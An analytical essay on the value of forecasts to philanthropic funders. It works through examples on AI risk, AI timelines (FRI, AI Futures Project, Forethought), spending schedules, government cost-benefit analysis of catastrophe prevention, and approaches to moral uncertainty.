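Funders rarely state what would change their minds, but the FTX Future Fund did in September 2022, when Beckstead, who worked there, announced its AI Worldview Prize. He wrote that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgements that outsiders had not examined enough, and that better judgements would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

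The announcement listed three probabilities. It used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that could cheaply replace human labour in any job, or that transformed the world to a comparable degree.

| Statement | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
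| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The fund wanted large changes because they would have clearer consequences for its work and be easier to recognise. An entrant who moved it from 15% to 12% would have won neither of the big prizes, which is sensible if the shift would not have altered a grant. The fund also offered prizes of $15,000 to $200,000 for other useful work, including the best critique of its position. Entrants might reasonably have doubted that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake, so Good Judgment was to choose a panel of superforecasters who could recommend awards that the fund had refused.

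Even so, the announcement did not specify which grants would grow or shrink if a probability crossed a threshold, or by how much. The probabilities were also Beckstead's own, and he noted that his colleagues did not necessarily share them.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the contest's deadline, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, now writing in a personal capacity, said the prizes were "very unlikely" to be paid. No public record of an award has turned up. We cannot know whether any entry would have crossed a threshold, or whether the fund would have moved its money if one had.

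The tournament's results allow a rough test. In FRI's survey afterwards, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, and AI experts put it at 6%. If the fund had adopted either number, its estimate would have fallen below the 7% threshold, and with the superforecasters' number it would have fallen below the 3% threshold too. But the fund set no end date for the disaster. When FRI moved the date to 2200, the medians rose to 3% and 7%, exactly on the thresholds. The fund also counted outcomes in which humanity survives with little of its potential left, which would push the numbers higher. So the tournament might have redirected hundreds of millions of dollars or none, depending on the question's end date and which outcomes it counted.

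Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes, and published the range of its judges' own probabilities. For AGI by 2043, they ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same two numbers the Future Fund had set as thresholds for changing course. For an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070, they ranged from about 5% to about 50%. When people inside one funder disagree this much, the funder has no single prior to put into the calculation and should repeat it for each person who controls part of the budget.

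### Matching the questions to the risks

Even an excellent forecasting organisation may ask about the wrong things for a particular funder. FRI's tournament covered several risks, but its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is only about AI, and some of its work on other risks also concerns AI. In one FRI study, summarised by the reference site Longterm Wiki, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters considered how language models might affect the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert thought that certain AI milestones would raise the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. Safeguards on AI models and screening of synthetic DNA orders could bring the risk nearly back to its original level. The study is useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for DNA screening, but offers little help in choosing between work on pandemics and work on nuclear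 war.

Sentinel watches for many kinds of risk, especially those that are hard to anticipate. It should appeal to funders who assign a good deal of probability to causes they cannot name. The tournament gives some reason to do that, because the superforecasters' medians for extinction from the five causes in the table add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their median of 1% for all causes. The gap may be partly an artefact, because participants answered the question about total risk separately and medians need not add up.

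Sentinel estimates that with full funding it would reduce existential risk from all sources combined by 0.035 percentage points, with a range from 0.004 to 0.11. A funder who counts only one of those risks should credit Sentinel with only the reduction in that risk.

A funder with a narrow view of which risks matter can sometimes fund only the relevant part of an organisation's work. Open Philanthropy's AI-risk programme, for example, paid for FRI's AI panel separately. Sentinel also lets donors fund single parts of its work, but it divides them by function, such as forecasting or distribution, rather than by risk. A funder that can move money between risks needs broader coverage. It also needs the organisation to use the same definition of disaster and the same end date for each risk. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether the ratio between two risks has crossed the point where it should change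 its grants.

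## How the funder's AI timelines change the value

If AI reaches a level in 2028 at which grants no longer make a difference, a forecast that arrives in 2029 is worthless to a funder, however accurate it is. The funder's AI timelines therefore limit how long it can use forecasts. They may also be wrong, and a forecast that corrects them may lead to better grants. These two effects need separate calculations, because short timelines always leave less time to use forecasts but may make a correction more urgent.

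### How long a forecast can be used

In the earlier example, a 70% accurate forecast was worth 0.16 per dollar to a funder with a prior of 0.2. With $100 million to spend evenly over the time left before advanced AI makes its grants irrelevant, that funder would gain 16 million units if the forecast were ready at once and the funder could move all its money the same day.

Now assume that the forecasters need a year to do their work and that the funder needs another to wind down old grants and find new ones. If three years remain, the funder will have spent two thirds of its money before it can act on the forecast, which is then worth 5.3 million units. If fifteen years remain, it can still direct thirteen years of spending, and the forecast is worth 13.9 million.

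*Share of the value that remains = (years left − years of delay) ÷ years left*

The share is zero if the delay is as long as the time left. A funder that thinks three and fifteen years equally likely should average the two results, which gives 9.6 million units. Using the nine-year midpoint would give 12.4 million, which is too high because the delay reduces the value much more when time is short.

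A year is probably too long for some kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that a hired team of superforecasters takes weeks, and that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has started to use AI models too. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) announced a dashboard that tracks AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risks in close to real time.

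If the forecast takes almost no time to produce but the funder still needs a year to respond, the value with three years left doubles to 10.7 million units. With fifteen years left, it rises by only 8%, to 14.9 million. Speed is therefore worth much more to funders with short timelines, but they should check what kind of question the fast forecasts can answer. When FRI tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another happens. A funder needs this kind of forecast to estimate how much a new law would reduce a risk.

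The fifteen-year figure of 13.9 million units is probably too high for a single forecast, because forecasts go out of date. If the forecast stays useful for only five years after the funder starts moving its grants, it guides a third of the fifteen years' spending and is worth 5.3 million units, the same as when three years remain. The funder would have to keep paying for updates to get the full value.

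### Forecasts that correct the funder's timelines

Some grants take years to produce results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder can choose between a slow grant and a fast one. The slow grant builds a research field by training students and founding organisations, and the fast grant pays existing researchers to start work at once. The slow grant yields 3 units of value per dollar if timelines are long and nothing if they are short. The fast grant yields 1 unit per dollar either way. If q is the funder's probability of long timelines, the slow grant's expected yield is 3q per dollar, so the two grants are equally good when q is one third.

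With q at 0.5, the funder chooses the slow grant and expects 1.5 per dollar. If it knew whether timelines were long or short, it would get 3 when they are long and 1 when they are short, an average of 2, so perfect information is worth 0.5 per dollar. With q at 0.9, the slow grant has only a 10% chance of being the wrong choice, in which case the funder gets 1 less per dollar than it could have, so perfect information is worth 0.1.

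| Prior for long timelines | Choice with no forecast | Perfect information adds | A 70% accurate forecast adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Slow | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Slow | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| One third | Either | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | Fast | 0.20 | 0 |

For the funder at 0.5, the fallible forecast is worth only a tenth as much as certainty. A forecast of short timelines lowers q to 0.3, barely below the break-even probability, so the funder gains little by switching.

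The delay matters more for a funder who wrongly assumes that timelines are long than for one who wrongly assumes they are short, because the first has less time left to act on the correction. The funder at 0.5 gains only by discovering that timelines are short. If short means three years and the funder takes two years to get the information and act on it, a third of the money is left to switch, and the value of perfect information falls from 0.5 to 0.17. The funder at 0.1 gains only by discovering that timelines are long. If long means fifteen years, the same delay leaves 13/15 of the money to switch, and the value falls from 0.2 to about 0.17.

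Real grants differ in this way. The research organisation Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* lists outreach to school and college students, support for candidates for junior political offices, and an AI safety community in China as worth more if timelines are long. It lists detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques as worth most if timelines are short. But it adds that work aimed at short timelines also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. If the fast grant yielded 2 under long timelines for that reason, the value of perfect information to the funder at 0.1 would halve to 0.1.

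### What forecasters expected in 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades, partly because they are about different events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind a scenario of rapid AI progress called AI 2027, forecasts when AI will take over the work of AI companies. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo brought his median date for this milestone forward by more than a year. The group updated its forecasts again in August, when Brendan Halstead lowered the probabilities from its model because he thought them too confident.

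In November the group changed its mind much more sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

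For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its expert panel about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The dates below assume that this happens. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) provides an older comparison, the Metaculus community's October 2022 forecast for AGI.

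| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 (Kokotajlo) | Automated coder | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 (Halstead) | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
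| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 (experts) | AGI | 25% by 2039, median 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 (superforecasters) | AGI | Median 2047 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | AGI | 25% by 2030, median 2040, 75% by 2072 |

Definitions explain some of the gap. AI could replace the researchers at one company well before it could do every office job at a reasonable price, and before most of a panel agreed that it could. But the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI is improving. Lifland and his co-authors think there is a substantial chance of an AI better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Such an AI would come close to meeting FRI's definition of AGI once a company sold it cheaply enough, yet FRI's median expert gives only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century.

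The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although their authors call for one. The time a funder has depends on what companies and governments do, so anyone using these dates should add some time for the chance of a slowdown.

The forecasts differ enough to change which grant a funder should choose. Suppose the slow grant needs about ten years to pay off. Multiplying the panel's medians together gives roughly an 80% chance that AGI takes longer than that, which favours the slow grant. The November forecasts give a 35–65% chance that the most capable kind of AI does not arrive before 2028. The chance that it still hasn't arrived presumably falls below a third over the following nine years, which favours the fast grant. A funder that trusts both groups equally would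 have a q of about 0.5, where perfect information is worth 0.5 per dollar before any delay.

New evidence may not settle the matter quickly, because people disagree about which evidence counts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI show much less capability in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. But in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most forecasters had predicted slower progress than occurred over the previous eighteen months.

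Forecasts of timelines can also change faster than grants. Less than three months before the November update, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast gave under a 4% chance that AI would by then be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, the figure the group now infers from METR's estimate. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 expected it in 2028 or 2029. A funder that needs a year to redirect its grants can't respond to changes like these unless it keeps some money uncommitted.

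### Whether money does more good under short timelines

A funder that thinks short timelines are unlikely might still plan for them if its money would do much more good in that case. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean a strategy's expected impact under a given timeline. The weight to give a scenario is then its probability multiplied by its leverage.

Forethought accepts that fewer resources go to preparing for short timelines and that they carry a greater risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. People often argue from these two points that short timelines have higher leverage, but Forethought thinks this argument leaves out too much. It compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and distinguishes two ways of doing good.

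*Takeover impact = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without takeover*

*Trajectory impact = improvement in the value of that future × chance of avoiding takeover*

Preventing an AI takeover in 2027 is worth less if humanity would have ended up under a dictatorship anyway. Two authors separately estimated the value of a future without AI takeover by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding several other disasters, such as a tiny group taking power, a war or pandemic, and people making bad values permanent.

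| AI research automated by | First author's estimate | Second author's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both put the highest value on 2035. The main problem with 2027 is that such fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and the main problem with 2045 is that China and other authoritarian governments would probably have more influence. By these figures, someone trying to prevent takeover should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by 29% or 54% more than in the 2035 scenario.

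Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass that test. It is less convinced that funders can, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well until there are projects and trained people to absorb the money. With more time, a funder's capital can grow, and it may eventually be able to hire AI workers in large numbers. But governments and other donors will also have had longer to act, so fewer good opportunities may remain. On balance, Forethought suggests that funders trying to prevent takeover focus on dates closer to 2035. For work on the trajectory, it tentatively suggests 2045, because humanity is more likely to have avoided takeover.

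These estimates are uncertain. The two authors differ fourfold on the value of the 2035 scenario, and they say they could easily have ranked short timelines first on another day. The assumption that China gains influence with time is itself a disputable forecast. The note also gives no figure for how much risk a funder could remove in each scenario, so its advice to funders depends on a qualitative judgement.

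If the advice is right, the delay matters less than it would if the scenarios were weighted by probability alone. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a funder thinks the 2027 and 2035 scenarios are equally likely. With a two-year delay, a forecast is useless in the 2027 scenario and keeps seven ninths of its value in the 2035 one, for an average of 39%. If money does one and a half times as much good in the 2035 scenario, the figure rises to 47%, because more of the funder's impact comes from the scenario in which it has time to use the forecast.

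Because takeover risk is linked to timelines, a forecast of timelines can also affect the choice between AI and global health. Suppose the funder gives short timelines a 25% chance, and puts the probability of high AI risk at 0.5 if timelines are short and 0.1 if they are long. Its overall prior is then 0.2, the break-even probability. If it learned for certain which timelines were right, it would choose AI when they were short and global health when they were long, and would gain about 0.19 per dollar, slightly more than it gains from the 70% accurate forecast of the risk itself.

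### How quickly to spend

Timelines also affect how much a funder should spend each year. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a single funder divides its capital between safety research, influence over AI developers, and savings that earn a return. Extra spending brings diminishing returns: doubling a year's research spending makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast. Research slowly goes out of date, and influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years. The two together determine how prepared the funder is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The funder chooses the spending schedule that gives the highest total of the following over all future years:

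*Chance that AGI arrives that year × chance of success if it does × discount for other catastrophes*

Cook and Corlouer used their own guesses for the inputs to calculate the best spending schedules for different timelines and levels of difficulty. These are the approximate shares of capital that the funder would spend each year, averaged over 2022–2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
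|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

If the problem is hard, moving the median AGI date from 2050 to 2030 multiplies the best spending rate by seven. Getting the rate wrong also matters more when timelines are short. At medium difficulty, the best schedule beats spending a constant 4% a year by about 39% with a 2030 median, but by only 12% with a 2050 median. If the problem is harder, it is better to spend faster when AGI is near but to save more when it is far off, so a funder needs forecasts of both the difficulty and the date.

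Spending faster also leaves less money that a forecast could influence. Ignoring investment returns, a funder that spends 30% of its remaining capital each year has 49% left after two years, compared with 81% for one that spends 10% a year.

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The estimate of the effective altruism community's wealth soon looked badly wrong. The authors put it at $32.3 billion, but $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which went bankrupt the month after the paper came out. Without his money, the community's wealth would have grown by about 6% a year since 2015, rather than the 21% they calculated. They found that slower growth calls for slower spending, though still faster than the community's rate at the time, which they put at 3% at most. They think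 the model's greatest weakness is its poor treatment of research paid for by others, which matters most if timelines are long.

In the model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, spending peaks after the most likely date for AGI. A commenter objected to this and wondered whether it discredited the model. The timing is odd, but it follows from the assumptions, because for a while the funder's money grows faster than the chance of AGI falls.

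An earlier model gives much lower spending rates. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, donors invest everything if AGI is very unlikely within the decade, and spend about 3% a year once the median date is within a few decades. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, which presents the same model, adds that the best rate never exceeds 5%, even with short timelines. One likely reason for the difference is that this model values money left over after AGI, whereas Cook and Corlouer count only the chance of success. A funder has to decide whether leftover money has value, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive won't help it decide.

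### Whether short timelines make forecasting useless

If a forecasting project takes a year and the funder needs another year to respond, the project will not change any grants before AI can replace the best human researchers, assuming the November forecasts are right.

FRI's chief executive took the opposite view in his reply to the 2026 attack on forecasting grants. He thinks the next few years are critical, partly because they will show whose forecasts deserve trust, and partly because reasonable people disagree so much about what the world will look like in 2030. He also finds people in AI unusually willing to use forecasts.

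His point about trust is weaker if timelines are short. If AI overtakes human researchers in 2027, funders will learn who was right only when they have few decisions left to make. If it doesn't, they will know by early 2028 that the AI Futures Project was too confident, and will have years to use that knowledge. A track record is therefore valuable mostly if timelines turn out to be longer. The disagreement about 2030 is a better reason to buy forecasts now, provided they arrive within weeks and the funder has money it can reallocate.

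Cook and Corlouer's model offers some support for this. It includes a "fire alarm", a reliable warning that AGI is a fixed time away. With six months' warning and 10% of its money to spend in that time, the funder does 36% better than with no alarm. With a year's warning and 20% of its money, it does 56% better. These gains are upper limits on what forecasters could provide, because the model's alarm is free and never false. A real funder could waste its reserves on a false alarm, and would also need a plan for spending the money quickly.

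Emrik's 2022 argument was partly about funders with settled priorities, but he also worried that forecasting takes talented researchers away from more useful work. He argued that forecasters sort through what people already know while problem-solvers produce something new, and that direct work also reveals a good deal about priorities. He compared forecasting to speeding up one part of a computer, which helps only as much as the computer uses that part. He also expected the first hours spent on a forecasting question to be worth far more than later ones, though he had no model to support this.

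Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, replied that forecasting helps people improve their picture of the world and discard inaccurate ones, and that estimates of nuclear risk had affected some decisions. He added that forecasting might show that AI safety is less important than people think. A day after posting, Emrik said he already partly disagreed with himself about how important his arguments were, and that evidence about particular cases would probably outweigh them. He had deliberately left out the arguments for forecasting because he expected readers to know them.

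His concern about talent still applies when timelines are short, because Forethought expects skilled people to be scarcer than money then. A forecasting organisation that hires someone who could have done safety research uses up scarce research time as well as money. Before paying for a panel of safety researchers, a funder with short timelines should find out whether generalist forecasters or AI systems could answer the same questions.

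## How moral weights and moral uncertainty change the value

Two funders can agree about AI risk and AI timelines and still make different grants because one cares more about people who haven't been born yet. The running example has so far left this difference implicit in grant A's payoffs. We can make it explicit by multiplying those payoffs by a moral weight, w. Grant A, the work on AI risk, then yields 3w per dollar if risk is high and 0.5w if it is low. Grant B, global health, still yields 1.

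### How the weight rescales a grant

For a funder with w = 2, grant A yields 6 or 1, so it is never worse than B. For a funder with w = 0.3, A yields 0.9 or 0.15 and is always worse. Neither funder would change its grant whatever it learned about AI risk, so even perfect information about that risk is worth nothing to them.

At w = 0.5, A yields 1.5 if risk is high and 0.25 if it is low, so the break-even probability of high risk rises from 0.2 to 0.6. A funder with a prior of 0.5 for high risk now chooses B. A 70% accurate forecast of high risk would raise that probability to 0.7, where A yields 1.125, or 0.125 more than B. The funder would get that forecast half the time, so the forecast is worth 0.0625 per dollar, compared with nothing at w = 1.

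*Break-even probability = 0.4 ÷ w − 0.2*

| Moral weight w | Break-even probability | A 70% forecast adds, prior 0.2 | A 70% forecast adds, prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (A is never worse) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.3 | None (B is always better) | 0 | 0 |

A forecast of AI risk can change the grant only if w is between a third and 2. The top of that range is six times the bottom because A does six times as much good when risk is high as when it is low. People's views about future generations differ by far more than that. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, quotes an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that 10²⁴ people may live in the future. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point does as much good as saving ten quadrillion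 lives. Someone who counts only the eight billion people alive now would say it does as much good as saving about 80 lives.

A funder with a settled view about future people probably has no use for a forecast that compares AI risk with global health. A forecast that compares two grants with the same beneficiaries, such as technical research and advocacy for a law on AI, may still be useful. In that case, doubling the weight on future people doubles both the value of the forecast and the good that the forecasters' fee would otherwise have done, so the weight doesn't affect whether the forecast is worth the fee.

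Weights on animals matter differently because they can add a third grant to the comparison. Suppose grant C would improve conditions for farmed hens. If the funder's weight for a hen makes C worth more than 3 per dollar, C beats A even when AI risk is high, and the forecast is again worthless. If C is worth 1.5, it replaces global health as the alternative, and the break-even probability for A rises to 0.4. The 70% forecast then loses all its value at a prior of 0.2 and becomes worth 0.125 at a prior of 0.5.

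### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies

A funder who gives little weight to future people may still have reason to spend money on preventing catastrophes, because catastrophes would also kill people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations don't matter at all.

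In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, and his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, to calculate a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. They propose a package of measures for the United States, including vaccine prototypes, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms-control diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

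They value that reduction using the "value of a statistical life", which government agencies infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death.

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so cutting the risk by 0.1 points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
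3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, and that alone exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley actually expect a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a more typical value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

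The weakest input is how much the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The paper asks the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit our evidence and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This is plausible but has not been measured. The argument for pandemics is firmer. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the package's pandemic measures cost. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so a government can justify this spending without forecasting unprecedented events.

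Shulman and Thornley also object to the usual longtermist argument, which starts from the huge number of people who might live in the future. It would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for minute reductions in risk. Voters would not accept that, which is a good reason for governments not to rely on the argument. A private donor spends its own money and doesn't need votes, so it is free to use a high w.

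### When the experts' dispute stops mattering

On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, their package is worth its cost if it reduces the decade's risk by about 0.062 percentage points. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, roughly a quarter of the risk they start from. Superforecasters and AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament differed by a factor of about eight on the risk of extinction from AI. If the true risk is eight times lower than Shulman and Thornley's starting figure and the package still removes a quarter of it, the reduction is 0.0625 points, just enough to justify the cost. With their less cautious values for a life and the discount rate, the package is worth its cost by a wide margin.

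A researcher who had been analysing the tournament's data made a related calculation in a personal capacity, without checking the workings. The researcher used the tournament's estimates, a value of $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate to estimate what the US government should pay to cut each risk by 1% of its initial level. For catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the total is about $44 billion, or $1.6 billion a year, including $21 billion for nuclear war and $8.4 billion for AI. The researcher concluded that even quite low estimates of risk justify high spending, provided that good enough ways to reduce the risk exist.

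The AI figure of $8.4 billion uses the superforecasters' median of 0.73%. Using the AI experts' median of 5% would raise it to about $58 billion. Whichever group is right, the government should fund a programme that would cut AI risk by 1% if it costs $5 billion and refuse if it costs $100 billion. The disagreement affects the decision only when the price is between $8.4 billion and $58 billion.

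A donor should require better cost-effectiveness than a government does, because a donor can improve health in poor countries for much less than $7 million per life saved. By the low estimate of its effect, the $400 billion package would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. By the best guess, it would cost $16,000 per life saved. A commenter on the researcher's calculation used a figure of about $5,000 a life for the Against Malaria Foundation. So a donor who cares only about people alive now should prefer malaria nets to the average measure in the package, although the best measures might still save lives for less than nets do.

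The same commenter recalled a much more optimistic estimate, that $100 million could reduce existential risk by about 0.01%. If that means percentage points, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, the cost is $125 per life saved. Even using the package's better figure, the two estimates of what money can achieve differ by more than a factor of a hundred. For this donor, evidence about how much risk a grant removes would be worth much more than settling the eightfold dispute about how much risk there is.

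If the moral weight is high or low enough, both camps' estimates fall on the same side of the break-even point, so their dispute doesn't affect whether the funder should make the grant.

### Doubts about the value of the future

A high w assumes that preventing extinction now would secure a long future. The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged this assumption. If the risk stays high in later centuries, humanity will probably die out fairly soon even if it survives this century, so preventing extinction now would save less of the future.

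Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive four more centuries, and halving the risk in this century alone adds half a century. If the risk is 10% in every century, humanity can expect to survive nine more, and halving this century's risk again adds half a century. So if a forecast shows that AI and other risks are permanently twice as high as the funder thought, the funder has no reason to place more value on a grant that halves this century's risk. The grant would reduce risk by a larger amount, but it would protect a proportionally shorter future.

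The result is very different if the danger is temporary. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, halving a 20% risk now adds 100 centuries in expectation, and halving a 10% risk adds 50. Because the funder gains twice as much when the present risk is 20% as when it is 10%, forecasts of that risk can be valuable. But nobody can check a forecast of whether the danger will pass until long after the grant.

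Kruus questions whether the future would be good at all. Well-known estimates of its value assume that people will have good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years, but Tetlock found that experts' political forecasts were close to chance after five years, and some demographers won't forecast populations more than about 30 years ahead. If we have no more reason to expect a good future than a bad one, Kruus finds that reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities. He considers it much more likely that we know something about the future but should allow for our ignorance, in which case the comparison also depends on how many people we expect to live.

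Poor long-range forecasting does not by itself show that good and bad futures are equally likely. People generally try to make their lives better, which may be some evidence even about the distant future. But moderate doubt about whether the future will be good lowers w a lot. If a good future and an equally large bad one have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the expected value is only a fifth of that of a certain good future. If almost all of grant A's value lies in the future, a funder's w would fall from 2 to 0.4. The funder's break-even probability would then be 0.8, and a 70% forecast that was worthless to it before would have some value if the funder's prior was between about 0.63 and 0.90.

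### Three ways to act on moral uncertainty

Many funders are unsure what value of w to use. Suppose a funder gives equal credence to w = 2 and w = 0.3, and assigns a prior probability of 0.2 to AI risk being high. Whether it should pay for a forecast depends on how it combines the two moral views.

**Maximising expected choiceworthiness.** "Choiceworthiness" is how strongly a moral theory favours an option. Tarsney describes the rule as summing each option's choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by each theory's probability. The funder then picks the option with the highest total. Here the average of the two weights is 1.15, so A yields either 3.45 or 0.575. Its expected yield is 1.15 per dollar, and the funder chooses it. After a forecast of low risk, A's expected yield falls to about 0.85 and the funder switches to B. The forecast is worth 0.091 per dollar, though it would be worth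 nothing to a funder certain of either weight.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness has a well-known weakness, which critics call fanaticism. A theory with enormous stakes can determine the decision even if the funder barely believes it. *How the Donor Compass model works*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a hypothetical donor with $10 million. The donor has 20% credence in a view that takes the far future at face value and 80% in one that distrusts the most optimistic estimates. The first view gives a biosecurity fund a score of about 10³¹, and the second gives global health about 20,000. Under the rule, the whole $10 million goes to biosecurity.

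A forecast comparing two catastrophes could easily change that grant, though no forecast about global health plausibly could. A nuclear fund scored only about 1% less than the biosecurity fund, so if scores rise in proportion to risk, a slightly higher estimate of the risk of nuclear war would move the money to the nuclear fund.

The funder can instead use a worldview split, in which it divides its budget in proportion to its credence in each moral view and spends each share as that view recommends. The donor in Rethink Priorities' example would give $8 million to global health and $2 million to biosecurity. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) observes that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no existing account of moral uncertainty supported it. The paper offers a justification based on bargaining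 between the views.

In the running example, the half of the budget governed by w = 2 always goes to A and the other half always goes to B. The forecast would not change either allocation, so it is worth zero.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares the decision to one made in a "moral parliament", where each moral view gets delegates in proportion to the funder's credence in it and the delegates decide together. The value of a forecast then depends on how the delegates decide. If each delegation spends its own share of the budget, the result is the same as a worldview split.

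If the delegates bargain, the forecast can have value again. Those for w = 2 strongly prefer funding A when risk is high, but are indifferent between A and B when it is low. Those for w = 0.3 lose little if the money goes to A when risk is high, but much more if it does when risk is low. The two groups could agree in advance to put the whole budget into A after a forecast of high risk and into B after a forecast of low risk.

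| Moral view | Good per dollar from an even split | Good per dollar from the bargain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.20 |
| w = 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

Both sides gain by their own standards, although neither would change its mind about the best grant. The bargain works only if both sides keep to it. After a forecast of high risk, the delegates for w = 0.3 would still rather fund B. A funder whose programme teams have separate budgets would therefore need a binding rule in place before the forecast arrives.

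### The two-envelopes problem

Grant B is the unit of measurement, so the figure of 0.091 assumes that a dollar of global health does the same amount of good on both moral views. The funder could as easily have held the value of grant A fixed and let the value of B vary, which would have given a different answer.

The difficulty takes its name from a puzzle about money. You hold one of two envelopes and know that one contains twice as much as the other. If yours contains $100, the other seems equally likely to contain $50 or $200, an average of $125, so it seems you should swap. But the same argument would apply if you had picked the other envelope. The contradiction comes from treating the amount in your own envelope as fixed and averaging over the other.

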